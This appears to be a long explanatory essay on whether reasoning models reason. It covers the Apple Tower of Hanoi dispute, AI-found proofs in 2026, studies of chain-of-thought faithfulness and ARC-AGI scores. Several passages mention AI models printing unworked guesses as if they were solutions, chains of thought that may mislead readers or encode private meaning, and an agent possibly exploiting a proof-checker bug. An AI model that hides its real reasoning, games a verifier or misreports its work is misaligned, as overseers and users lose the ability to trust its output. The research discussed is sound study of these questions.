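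The calculation doesn't fit all of Apple's data, however. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it should roughly square the success rate. If Claude solved 80% of the seven-disk puzzles, it should have solved about 64% of the eight-disk ones, but it solved hardly any. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should also come at about the same point however many disks there are. Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. So either Claude's error rate rose with the size of the puzzle, or Claude stopped working through the moves in the same way.

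DeepSeek-R1 fits better. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, and squaring that rate gives an expected rate of about 3% at nine disks, or less than one success in 25 attempts. The team reports that R1 collapsed at nine disks.

In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random token choice was causing slips. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated, so a long answer gives it many chances to make an unlucky choice. The team reran R1 at "temperature zero", a setting that always takes the most probable token. R1 collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than before. It also collapsed in Blocks World with four blocks, where it had scored 44.1% with random choice.

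These runs are good evidence that unlucky choices were not the main cause. But they don't refute the arithmetic in the table, because the most probable token can also be wrong. A model that errs on one move in a hundred will fail at long puzzles whether its errors are random or fixed by its calculations.

### The reply that was meant as a joke

The best-known reply to Apple was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to The Decoder, he later called the paper a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying he had meant it as "obvious satire" until a researcher told him that conference submissions are often about as good. Many readers took the paper seriously. Shin (2025) presented it as real research from Anthropic in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a journal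 club's write-up of the Apple paper, and later had to add a correction.

The most important error concerned output length. The first version assumed that a model had to reprint its whole list of moves at every step of its reasoning. On that assumption, a 64,000-token limit runs out at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed, so the limit seemed to explain the collapse. Commenters pointed out that the models print the list only once, at roughly ten tokens per move, so twelve disks fit within the limit (about 41,000 tokens) and thirteen don't (about 82,000). The corrected version acknowledges that most models collapsed well before thirteen disks.

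The objections in Lawsen's paper aren't wrong just because it was called a joke, and more careful critics raised most of them too. The most useful of these critiques is *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025). Lawrence Chan, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reran part of Apple's experiment and read what the models wrote. He too thought Lawsen's paper was sloppy, and noted that it made a false claim about the computational complexity of Blocks World.

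### Did the models run out of room?

The models could not have written full answers to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles in the required format, however well they reasoned. A puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, which is five times what the models could write. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than twelve disks.

A limit on output length can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. The Apple team also points out that the first wrong move came around move 40 or 50 out of 255.

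In the corrected version, Lawsen argues instead that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. He quotes a model's output from someone else's rerun: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Chan saw something similar with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From nine disks upwards, it wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list of moves without working them out. Chan thinks this may come from training, which rewards models for solving mathematics problems and writing code, but hardly ever for executing an algorithm by hand over hundreds of steps.

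Chan's observation explains the shorter chains of thought better than a fundamental limit on reasoning does, because a model that stops working through the moves and prints a guess uses fewer tokens. Such guessing also helps explain why Claude's accuracy dropped faster than it would have with a constant error rate. But Chan reports the behaviour from nine disks up, and Claude was already failing at eight. He also checked only two of the four puzzles in detail.

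Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), a group in Spain, tested the output explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached in the last one. They ran ten trials at every size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. They also had two copies of the model take turns, which produced worse results. The copies began to have trouble at four disks, and in most trials they kept making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

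The model still failed when it wrote its moves in short replies, so the length of a single reply can't be the whole problem. But accumulated errors could explain the failure, because eight disks take 255 moves whether the model writes them in one reply or in fifty, and one mistake spoils the solution.

### The boat that was too small

The most damaging criticism of Apple's paper concerned River Crossing. The team gave the boat two seats for puzzles with two or three pairs and three seats for larger ones. With three seats, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Earlier mathematical work, cited by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, shows that a puzzle with N pairs and k seats has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Lawsen objected that the models were given a score of zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles. He also says the models recognised that these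 puzzles were impossible, but gives no example.

Readers of Chan's post noticed that the appendix to the first version of Apple's paper could be read as restricting the three-seat boat to five pairs or fewer, but the main text gave three seats for all the larger puzzles. The revised paper omits puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues explain there that a four-seat boat changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning, but they don't say outright that they had posed impossible puzzles.

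Their defence of the main finding is sound but limited. The impossible puzzles start at six pairs, so they can't explain why the models mostly collapsed at three. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves with a two-seat boat, and Claude typically went wrong at about the fourth move.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, it had little difficulty with two-seat boats, and with four-seat boats it succeeded even with 100 pairs. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with three seats. The two-seat result is the most informative because it includes the three-pair puzzle that the models in Apple's experiment had failed to solve. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of those models, so the improvement is probably due more to the model than to the test.

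The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat with four seats allows a simple routine. One pair stays in the boat and ferries the other pairs over one at a time, which takes 99 trips across and 98 back. Everyone is always with their own agent, so no rule is broken. A solver that spots this routine has nothing left to plan, but it must still write out all 197 moves without a mistake. Gemini did so reliably, although it couldn't get through 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi in small pieces. The number of moves evidently matters less than how hard it is to keep track of the position.

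Chan also found a weakness in the River Crossing results that he calls the best case he can make for the Apple paper. The old puzzle is usually about jealous husbands or missionaries and cannibals, and models did much better on three pairs with those characters than with actors and agents. Claude's final answer was sometimes correct even though its chain of thought had failed to find a solution, which suggests that it was recalling an answer from its training data. The result resembles the one with shuffled alphabets, where a less familiar presentation lowered the score even though the rules stayed the same.

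### Is a longer solution a harder one?

Shojaee and colleagues described the puzzles as low, medium or high in complexity according to N, and compared them by the number of moves in the solution. Some of their results look strange on that measure. Claude was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

Chan's explanation is that someone who knows the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi can follow it without ever choosing between moves. In River Crossing, several moves are legal at most points and some lead to a dead end, so the solver has to search. Lawsen makes the same point about Blocks World. By his account, Apple's prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, which is much harder to find than any sequence that works, although the checking program would have accepted either. The revised paper prints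 the prompt without the word "minimum".

The Apple team replies that River Crossing with three pairs has a small search space, far smaller than that of the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. They suspect that the models had seen few River Crossing solutions in training. Chan disputes this too, since solutions for three pairs are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia. The two sides are closer on the main point than they seem, because the team accepts that the number of moves is a poor guide for comparing different puzzles, and says it mainly used N to track a model's behaviour within a single puzzle.

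Even that works only for some puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a larger N means more of the same work. In River Crossing, the replication found five pairs with three seats hardest, while 100 pairs with four seats was easy. A chart of River Crossing accuracy against N therefore combines the effects of the number of people and the size of the boat.

### Writing a program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to solve the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi by writing a short program that prints the moves. He reports very high accuracy with answers under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a precise accuracy figure. Chan also says that leading models can easily write such a program. Chan argues that a model understands the puzzle if it can program the solution, explain it and carry out short versions. He adds that he couldn't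 write out 1,023 moves without a mistake himself and would write a program too.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that they were testing the model's own reasoning, and that programs for these puzzles are so common that a model has probably seen them in training. They compare their test to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand. The teacher knows software could give the answer, but wants to find out whether the students understand the method.

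The comparison is fair, but it also weakens Apple's case. A teacher who wanted to know whether a student understood integration wouldn't set a single problem with 255 steps and give no marks if the solution had one slip, because that would mostly test accuracy and patience. But a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence of understanding, because textbooks contain many of them. A better test would ask for a program that solves a puzzle with altered rules, so that the model couldn't copy a familiar one.

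If the models had already learned the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, as Chan thinks, then the experiment that supplied it in the prompt gave them no new information, and their difficulty was always in carrying it out. The Apple team tried to meet this objection by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for it is a search, in which the model tries each possible move and goes back when it gets stuck, so the model still had to find the solution. The lack of improvement on Checker Jumping is therefore much less surprising than the paper suggests.

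Marcus quotes Iman Mirzadeh, one of Apple's lead researchers, as saying that the models' written reasoning shows a process that is "not logical and intelligent". (Whether that text reflects what the model is doing is disputed.) Mirzadeh isn't arguing that only models have limits, and Marcus concedes that many people would get the eight-disk puzzle wrong. Marcus doesn't think this excuses the models, because he expects an artificial general intelligence to combine human flexibility with the reliability of a computer. The programmer Simon Willison has little interest in questions about artificial general intelligence. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison (2025) thought that the Apple paper got more attention than it deserved, since reasoning models are useful whether or not they can solve these puzzles, and tools make them more useful.

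Lawsen's points about impossible puzzles and solution length hold up well, and Apple changed its experiment in response to the first. He is also right that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles could not fit in the space allowed. The models' success with programs shows that they could state the procedure, which is less than the "intact reasoning capabilities" he claims. His own corrected figures contradict his explanation of the collapse at eight disks. Apple's result still shows that several reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a simple, well-known procedure for a few hundred steps without tools. This weakness matters to anyone who relies on a model to follow long instructions that way, but it is far from showing that the models' thinking is an illusion.

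### Whether newer models still fail

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus says the result fits his argument since 1998 that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data and badly on others. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, holds a related view that leaves more room for progress. He told Quanta Magazine that Apple had exposed the models' "inference horizon", the limit of how far their training lets them follow a series of steps. Newer models seem able to follow more steps, though the improvement is uneven. He thinks that most of the time they probably still haven't learned the algorithm, and that they do better because they were trained with more examples and better-designed rewards.

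Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, told the same magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and blamed a quirk in how developers had trained older models. He said that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem and that he would find it interesting to see the experiments repeated. The article doesn't describe the quirk or include puzzle scores for the newer models. Bubeck is well placed to know how OpenAI's models behave, but he also works for the company that sells them.

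Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant new test, reported in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They used nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four, and again checked every answer with a program. Their models included OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, all newer than those Apple tested. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and a model that improved on one kind of puzzle didn't necessarily improve on others.

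This is evidence that the collapse persists in models later than the ones Apple tested, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Utsho and colleagues hypothesize that a model with real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns would collapse abruptly. But they also give the formula for accumulating errors and note that it leads to a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. By their own formula, either kind of model could show an abrupt drop.

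Their study also does not test Bubeck's claim, because it includes no model as recent as GPT-5.5. No one appears to have published results for Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or any later model, so his statement has not yet been confirmed or refuted.

Such a run would be cheap, but a good score on eight or ten disks wouldn't settle the disagreement with Kambhampati, who also expects newer models to get further. Cutting the error rate from one wrong move in a thousand to one in ten thousand would raise the success rate on ten disks from 36% to 90%, yet the collapse would come only about three disks later. A more useful experiment would measure the error rate per move as the puzzles grow and on puzzles with unfamiliar rules. If a model has learned to follow procedures in general, the rate should stay about the same in both cases, but if Kambhampati is right, it should rise once the puzzles go beyond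 what the training examples cover.

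## Mathematical success and the model's written reasoning

A month after Apple's paper, reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so a sceptic could still suppose that the models were drawing on similar problems from their training, but results over the next year and a half made that explanation much less plausible.

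In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square make four such pairs, and squashing the square until one diagonal also has length one makes a fifth. Large square grids contain many such pairs if the unit is chosen well. For example, if the unit equals five grid steps, a point deep inside the grid is one unit from twelve others. Four of these lie along its row and column, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other (because 3² + 4² = 5²).

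The best grids give roughly n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same would be true of any arrangement. The model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, for some fixed δ > 0. OpenAI says that this was a general-purpose reasoning model and that outside mathematicians checked the proof. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that this was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found "exciting in itself".

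### The proofs of autumn 2026

In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Häggström (2026) recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving an open problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

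The newest result is from 4 December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by showing that some spaces match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that a computer has checked the proof for one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers give infinitely many such spaces.

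Negative findings became outdated just as fast. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it improved a known bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy it. Within four months, it was clear that this failure did not mark a limit of AI mathematics.

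### What a correct proof shows about a model

Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. A correct proof is a series of such steps. If "the model can reason" means that it can produce sound arguments that nobody had produced before, then the mathematical results show that it can. How the model arrives at those arguments remains in dispute.

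When a model writes a proof, the proof is its final answer, and other people can check it line by line. The proof can be correct even if steps in the model's chain of thought are wrong or irrelevant. A score on a benchmark such as GSM8K is weaker evidence than a proof in this respect, because the benchmark grades only the final answer to each problem, not the argument for it.

Checks on the Riemann proof were unusually thorough. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the proof met. The formal statement had to express the hypothesis correctly, all 17 million lines of code had to compile, the final theorem had to be that same statement, and several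 independent checkers had to accept the exported proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without error.

A correct theorem does not by itself show what a model can do alone. In an announcement that Borretti (2026) quotes at length in *Re*, Alpöge says he steered towards a combination of two ideas from a simplified setting, one of them already new and "shocking". He says he guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the pseudonymous number theorist Persiflage (2026) can't tell how much of Alpöge's success comes from his skill with AI systems and how much from access to better models and more computing power. The unit distance result is clearer evidence of what a model can do alone, since Quanta Magazine reports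 that the model solved the problem in one attempt. The Navier–Stokes proof is less clear evidence. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures that a benchmark would count, so the models may have solved only the famous problems that happened to suit them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a reply from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who accepts that this suspicion was reasonable about earlier results but says that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch. Solving a problem chosen beforehand is much better evidence of a model's ability than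 a success picked out afterwards.

### Training on traces from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group studied the chain of thought. Large models produce long, ambiguous chains in English, so it's hard to tell whether a given one is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models (about 380 million parameters) from scratch on mazes in a 30-by-30 grid.

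Each of their training examples contained a maze, a record of a search for the exit, and the correct path. The search used A*, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore. It scores each cell by adding the number of steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the steps left. The algorithm repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest score, marks it as closed, and adds its neighbours to the list. Each of these operations became a short line in the record, or trace, so a program could check a trace exactly.

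The group then made a second training set by shuffling the traces, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the search record of another maze. A third set had no traces. Each set held 500,000 examples, and every test used 1,000 new mazes.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching, no loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
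| Branching, no loops | Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves with loops | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

On branching mazes, models that wrote a trace first did about eight times as well as models that didn't, and almost as much so whether the training traces belonged to the right maze or had been swapped. On the other kinds of maze in the table, models trained on swapped traces did better. So the benefit of writing a trace doesn't have to come from what the trace means to a reader. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%.

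They also trained the finished models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths and ignored the traces, which is similar to how developers train reasoning models. The model trained on correct traces for mazes with randomly placed walls improved its accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This result supports Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, who told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought.

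Some of the group's other evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. When the model trained on branching mazes with correct traces solved a maze of the same kind, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. In a separate experiment with longer searches, the figure fell to 51.8%, and the group concluded that the model had picked up the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. But the checker rejects a trace for a single bad operation. A trace of 4,000 tokens has about 800 operations, and an error rate of one operation in 1,200 would invalidate about half of such traces. As with the Tower of Hanoi, rare errors add up over many steps, so the lower figure doesn't establish whether the model learned the procedure.

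The results with swapped traces are harder to dismiss, but they don't show what the model computed. At test time the model wrote out a search unrelated to the maze it was given, then produced a correct path through that maze, so it must have found the path by an internal process that the trace doesn't describe. That process could be a good general method or a collection of shortcuts. Part of the gain may also come from training, since even a swapped trace contains general information about how mazes work. A model trained only on mazes may also use its traces quite differently from one trained on human explanations, though the group got broadly similar results when it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an ordinary pre-trained model, on the same data.

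The experiment also bears on Apple's finding that chains of thought got shorter as the puzzles became too hard. Shojaee and colleagues treated length as a measure of effort. In the maze models, trace length correlated with the amount of search required only on mazes of the kind used in training. On an unfamiliar kind, the correlation was 0.02. Length can reflect patterns in the training data, so a short chain of thought isn't good evidence of reduced effort.

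### Dots in place of words

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), an older experiment from New York University, tested whether models need written reasoning at all. The researchers trained small models on artificial tasks, such as finding whether three items in a list add up to zero, and replaced the usual working with a row of dots. The models could solve the tasks with dots in place of a chain of thought. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense".

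This works because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A dot carries no information, but it gives the model another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the results. Models had difficulty learning to use these extra positions, however. When the training data mixed dots with worked steps, the dots gave no improvement on lists of 12 or 14 items. One model scored above 95% on lists of ten, but it was hardly using the dots, since it still scored 93.0% with nine-tenths of them removed.

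*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had not been trained to use dots. The gains were modest. On questions that required recalling two facts and adding them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about the position of a letter, either filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had not yet seen the question.

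These experiments show that models can do useful work that leaves no readable record. They don't show that dots could replace the text in long proofs. A model can read back a written intermediate result and build on it, but a row of dots is the same whatever the model has worked out so far. *State over Tokens* (2025) explains this difference by treating the written tokens as the state of the process, which they carry from one cycle of computation to the next. A new cycle starts with each token. The model is like a person who forgets everything once a minute and has to continue from their own notes. The notes must contain what the person needs, but they could be in a private code that looks like ordinary English and means something else. On this view, a chain of thought can be essential to the answer and still mislead anyone who reads it.

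### Steps that hardly affect the answer

A third experiment measured which steps mattered in the chains of thought of full-sized reasoning models. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, interrupted a model after a given step, made it answer immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it had reached with its full chain. They then slightly changed the numbers in that step and measured the probability again.

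A step might look unimportant only because earlier steps already contain the same information. The team therefore ran the comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers changed too. If N is the change in probability in the first comparison and S the change in the second, the step's "true-thinking score" is

½ (|N| + |S|).

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.980 to 0.976 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.310 to 0.306 when they aren't. Both differences are 0.004, so the score is 0.004. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less.

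On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the team deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps and had it answer from the rest, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined its accuracy.

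Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and its average chain fell from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly the share that remained. The cut was a third.)

A reader of a chain of thought therefore can't assume that each step contributed to the answer. But in two of these three models most steps did have some measurable effect, which makes their chains very different from the dots. The score can also miss a step's role in finding the answer. A mathematician could delete a failed attempt from a finished solution without harming it, yet might never have found the solution without that attempt. Zhao and colleagues scored and deleted steps in chains that were already complete, so they measured what a model needs to state an answer it has worked out, which may be less than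 it needed to find it. The problems were also fairly easy for these models. A model that can nearly answer a question at once has little use for most of its working, but it may need more of it on an open research problem.

### Approximate retrieval, or reasoning as a human would

Kambhampati accepts that the models work, and said of the unit distance result that "we are in wondrous times". He hypothesizes that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" over its training data, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the intermediate tokens add material to the model's input that makes a correct continuation more likely, much as mumbling related words can help a person recall a name, rather than recording a train of thought. Mathematics and code suit such a system because their answers can be checked, which gives developers huge numbers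 of successful examples to train on.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds nearly the opposite view. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told Quanta Magazine, adding that people don't use Lean when they reason. He also said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof, so anyone could look at it. But OpenAI released a rewritten summary, which two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

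Neither man has made formal predictions, but their views imply different ones. If Kambhampati is right, success on new problems should depend on how closely the necessary steps resemble steps in the training data. A model could combine known techniques in new ways, but it should fail on problems that require a kind of step absent from that data. If Bubeck is right, a model should handle an unfamiliar step about as well as a mathematician with the same knowledge. It should also reach its answer through its chain of thought, so changing a key step should change what follows.

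The unit distance proof is hard to explain as simple retrieval, since there was no solution to retrieve. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later experiment in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the same problem in a harness that runs many agents and passes partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After 15 rounds, the system had written a 22-page draft that used tools from number theory and had the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. It had no internet access, so it could not have looked up the answer during the run. If the solution wasn't in its training data either, a second company's model had reached the same unexpected idea. However, the harness contributed to the result, and by then not everybody expected the problem to be resolved the other way.

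Kambhampati can reply that both systems recombined published techniques. The Poincaré result fits this description well. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) writes that one of OpenAI's two proofs follows a research programme he helped develop and uses objects he and two colleagues defined in earlier papers. But most human proofs also rest on other people's definitions and methods. If "retrieval" includes finding the right combination for a problem that defeated experts for decades, it includes much of what people mean by mathematical reasoning. In that case, the two sides disagree more about what to call the models' abilities than about what the models can do.

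Kambhampati would have to name in advance a kind of problem that retrieval can't solve to keep the hypothesis distinct. The autumn's proofs have made that harder, and the version of the hypothesis closest to pattern matching now looks implausible for the strongest models. The proofs support Bubeck's claim that these models reason "like a human" less than one might expect, because a correct proof can be found in many ways. The experiments on traces, dots and decorative steps also all count against reading the chain of thought as a transcript. OpenAI could test his claim by altering a lemma halfway through a raw chain of thought and letting the model continue, but outsiders have neither the raw chains nor the model.

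### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell, the Santa Fe Institute researcher who took part in the letter-string dispute, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models work better than ordinary language models, but that the reasoning they write out doesn't necessarily reflect how they reach their answers, and much of it can be removed. She worries that a model may be right for the wrong reasons. She thinks that for people to trust a model, its correct answers need to rest on sound reasons, including in fields where no program can check them.

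In mathematics, a good reply is that a checked proof needs no account of its origin. None of the four conditions for the Riemann proof concerns how Alpöge and Claude found it, and the theorem would be just as true if the proof had come from approximate retrieval. This reply depends on the checker being reliable. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a burst of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner had seen no agent attempt this without being asked to. He wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept false proofs, and the Riemann proof passed it.

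In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object that mathematicians want more than correctness. They argue that people should be able to understand and share a proof, so that its ideas can convince a reader who doesn't trust anyone else's word. The Riemann proof doesn't meet that standard yet. Its written version runs to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *After the heroes* (2026), McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

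This is a fair complaint about the proof's value to mathematicians, but it isn't evidence that the model failed to reason, since an argument can be sound even if it is unreadable. Mathematicians can also make AI proofs clearer. They simplified the unit distance argument, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have unpacked the proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the results OpenAI released in October.

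Mitchell's worry is more serious where nobody can check the answer. Suppose a company asks a model which of two drugs to develop, and the model recommends the first with ten pages of reasons. No proof checker can verify the recommendation, and the company may not learn for years whether it was right. The model's record in mathematics is some evidence that it can handle a long argument, but the training behind that record relied on checkable answers. An executive who reads the ten pages may be persuaded by steps that had almost no influence on the recommendation.

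## ARC-AGI-1 and ConceptARC: right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) looked directly for right answers reached for the wrong reasons. They used puzzles in the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019 and which is now called ARC-AGI-1.

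An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid of each pair is a changed version of the first. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Grids range from 1 × 1 to 30 × 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two people who have never played cards reach the same standard at a game, one after five rounds and the other after five thousand. A test of their play would score them equally, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, at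 least about cards. Likewise, a developer can get a high score on almost any fixed task by supplying enough training data, without making the system more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

Chollet designed ARC to prevent this. Each task has its own rule, so remembering one answer doesn't help with the next. He also kept 200 of the 1,000 original tasks private. The rules are meant to need only "core knowledge" that people have from very early in life, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry. Knowing a lot of facts should therefore give a solver no advantage.

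A model that can do nothing except ARC can still get a middling score on it, because the design doesn't stop anyone from training a model on similar puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on only ARC puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks. According to Vakde, every concept those tasks need also appears in the public training tasks.

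### How people read o3's score in December 2024

The 2024 ARC competition offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85% on 100 private tasks, and the best entry reached about 54%. Then a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which could not enter the competition, took a separate test of 100 unpublished tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its scores as 75.7% and, with 172 times as much computation, 87.5%. (ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the competitions.)

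Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". Willison (2024) quotes his comparison with OpenAI's earlier GPT models, which had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. In Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich calls the leap very impressive but says that nobody can judge how impressive without knowing how o3 works. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reports that Chollet also considered the test close to saturation, since combinations of other approaches already scored above 81%.

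Whether o3 had beaten people depended on which people it was compared with. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that crowd-workers recruited online averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks, which are somewhat easier than the private ones. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, but there is no further information about who they were.

The run's training and cost limit what it showed. OpenAI had trained this o3 on the public training tasks, which the rules allowed, but by Chollet's definition practice counts against a system's efficiency. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, notes that the lower setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. If the price rose in line with the computation, the higher setting cost nearly $2,900 a puzzle. The scores were still good evidence that a language model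 could solve new puzzles of a kind that earlier models had failed to solve. But they could not show what sort of rules it had used, because the test scored only the final grid.

OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the version that had been tested. Beger and colleagues studied the released version.

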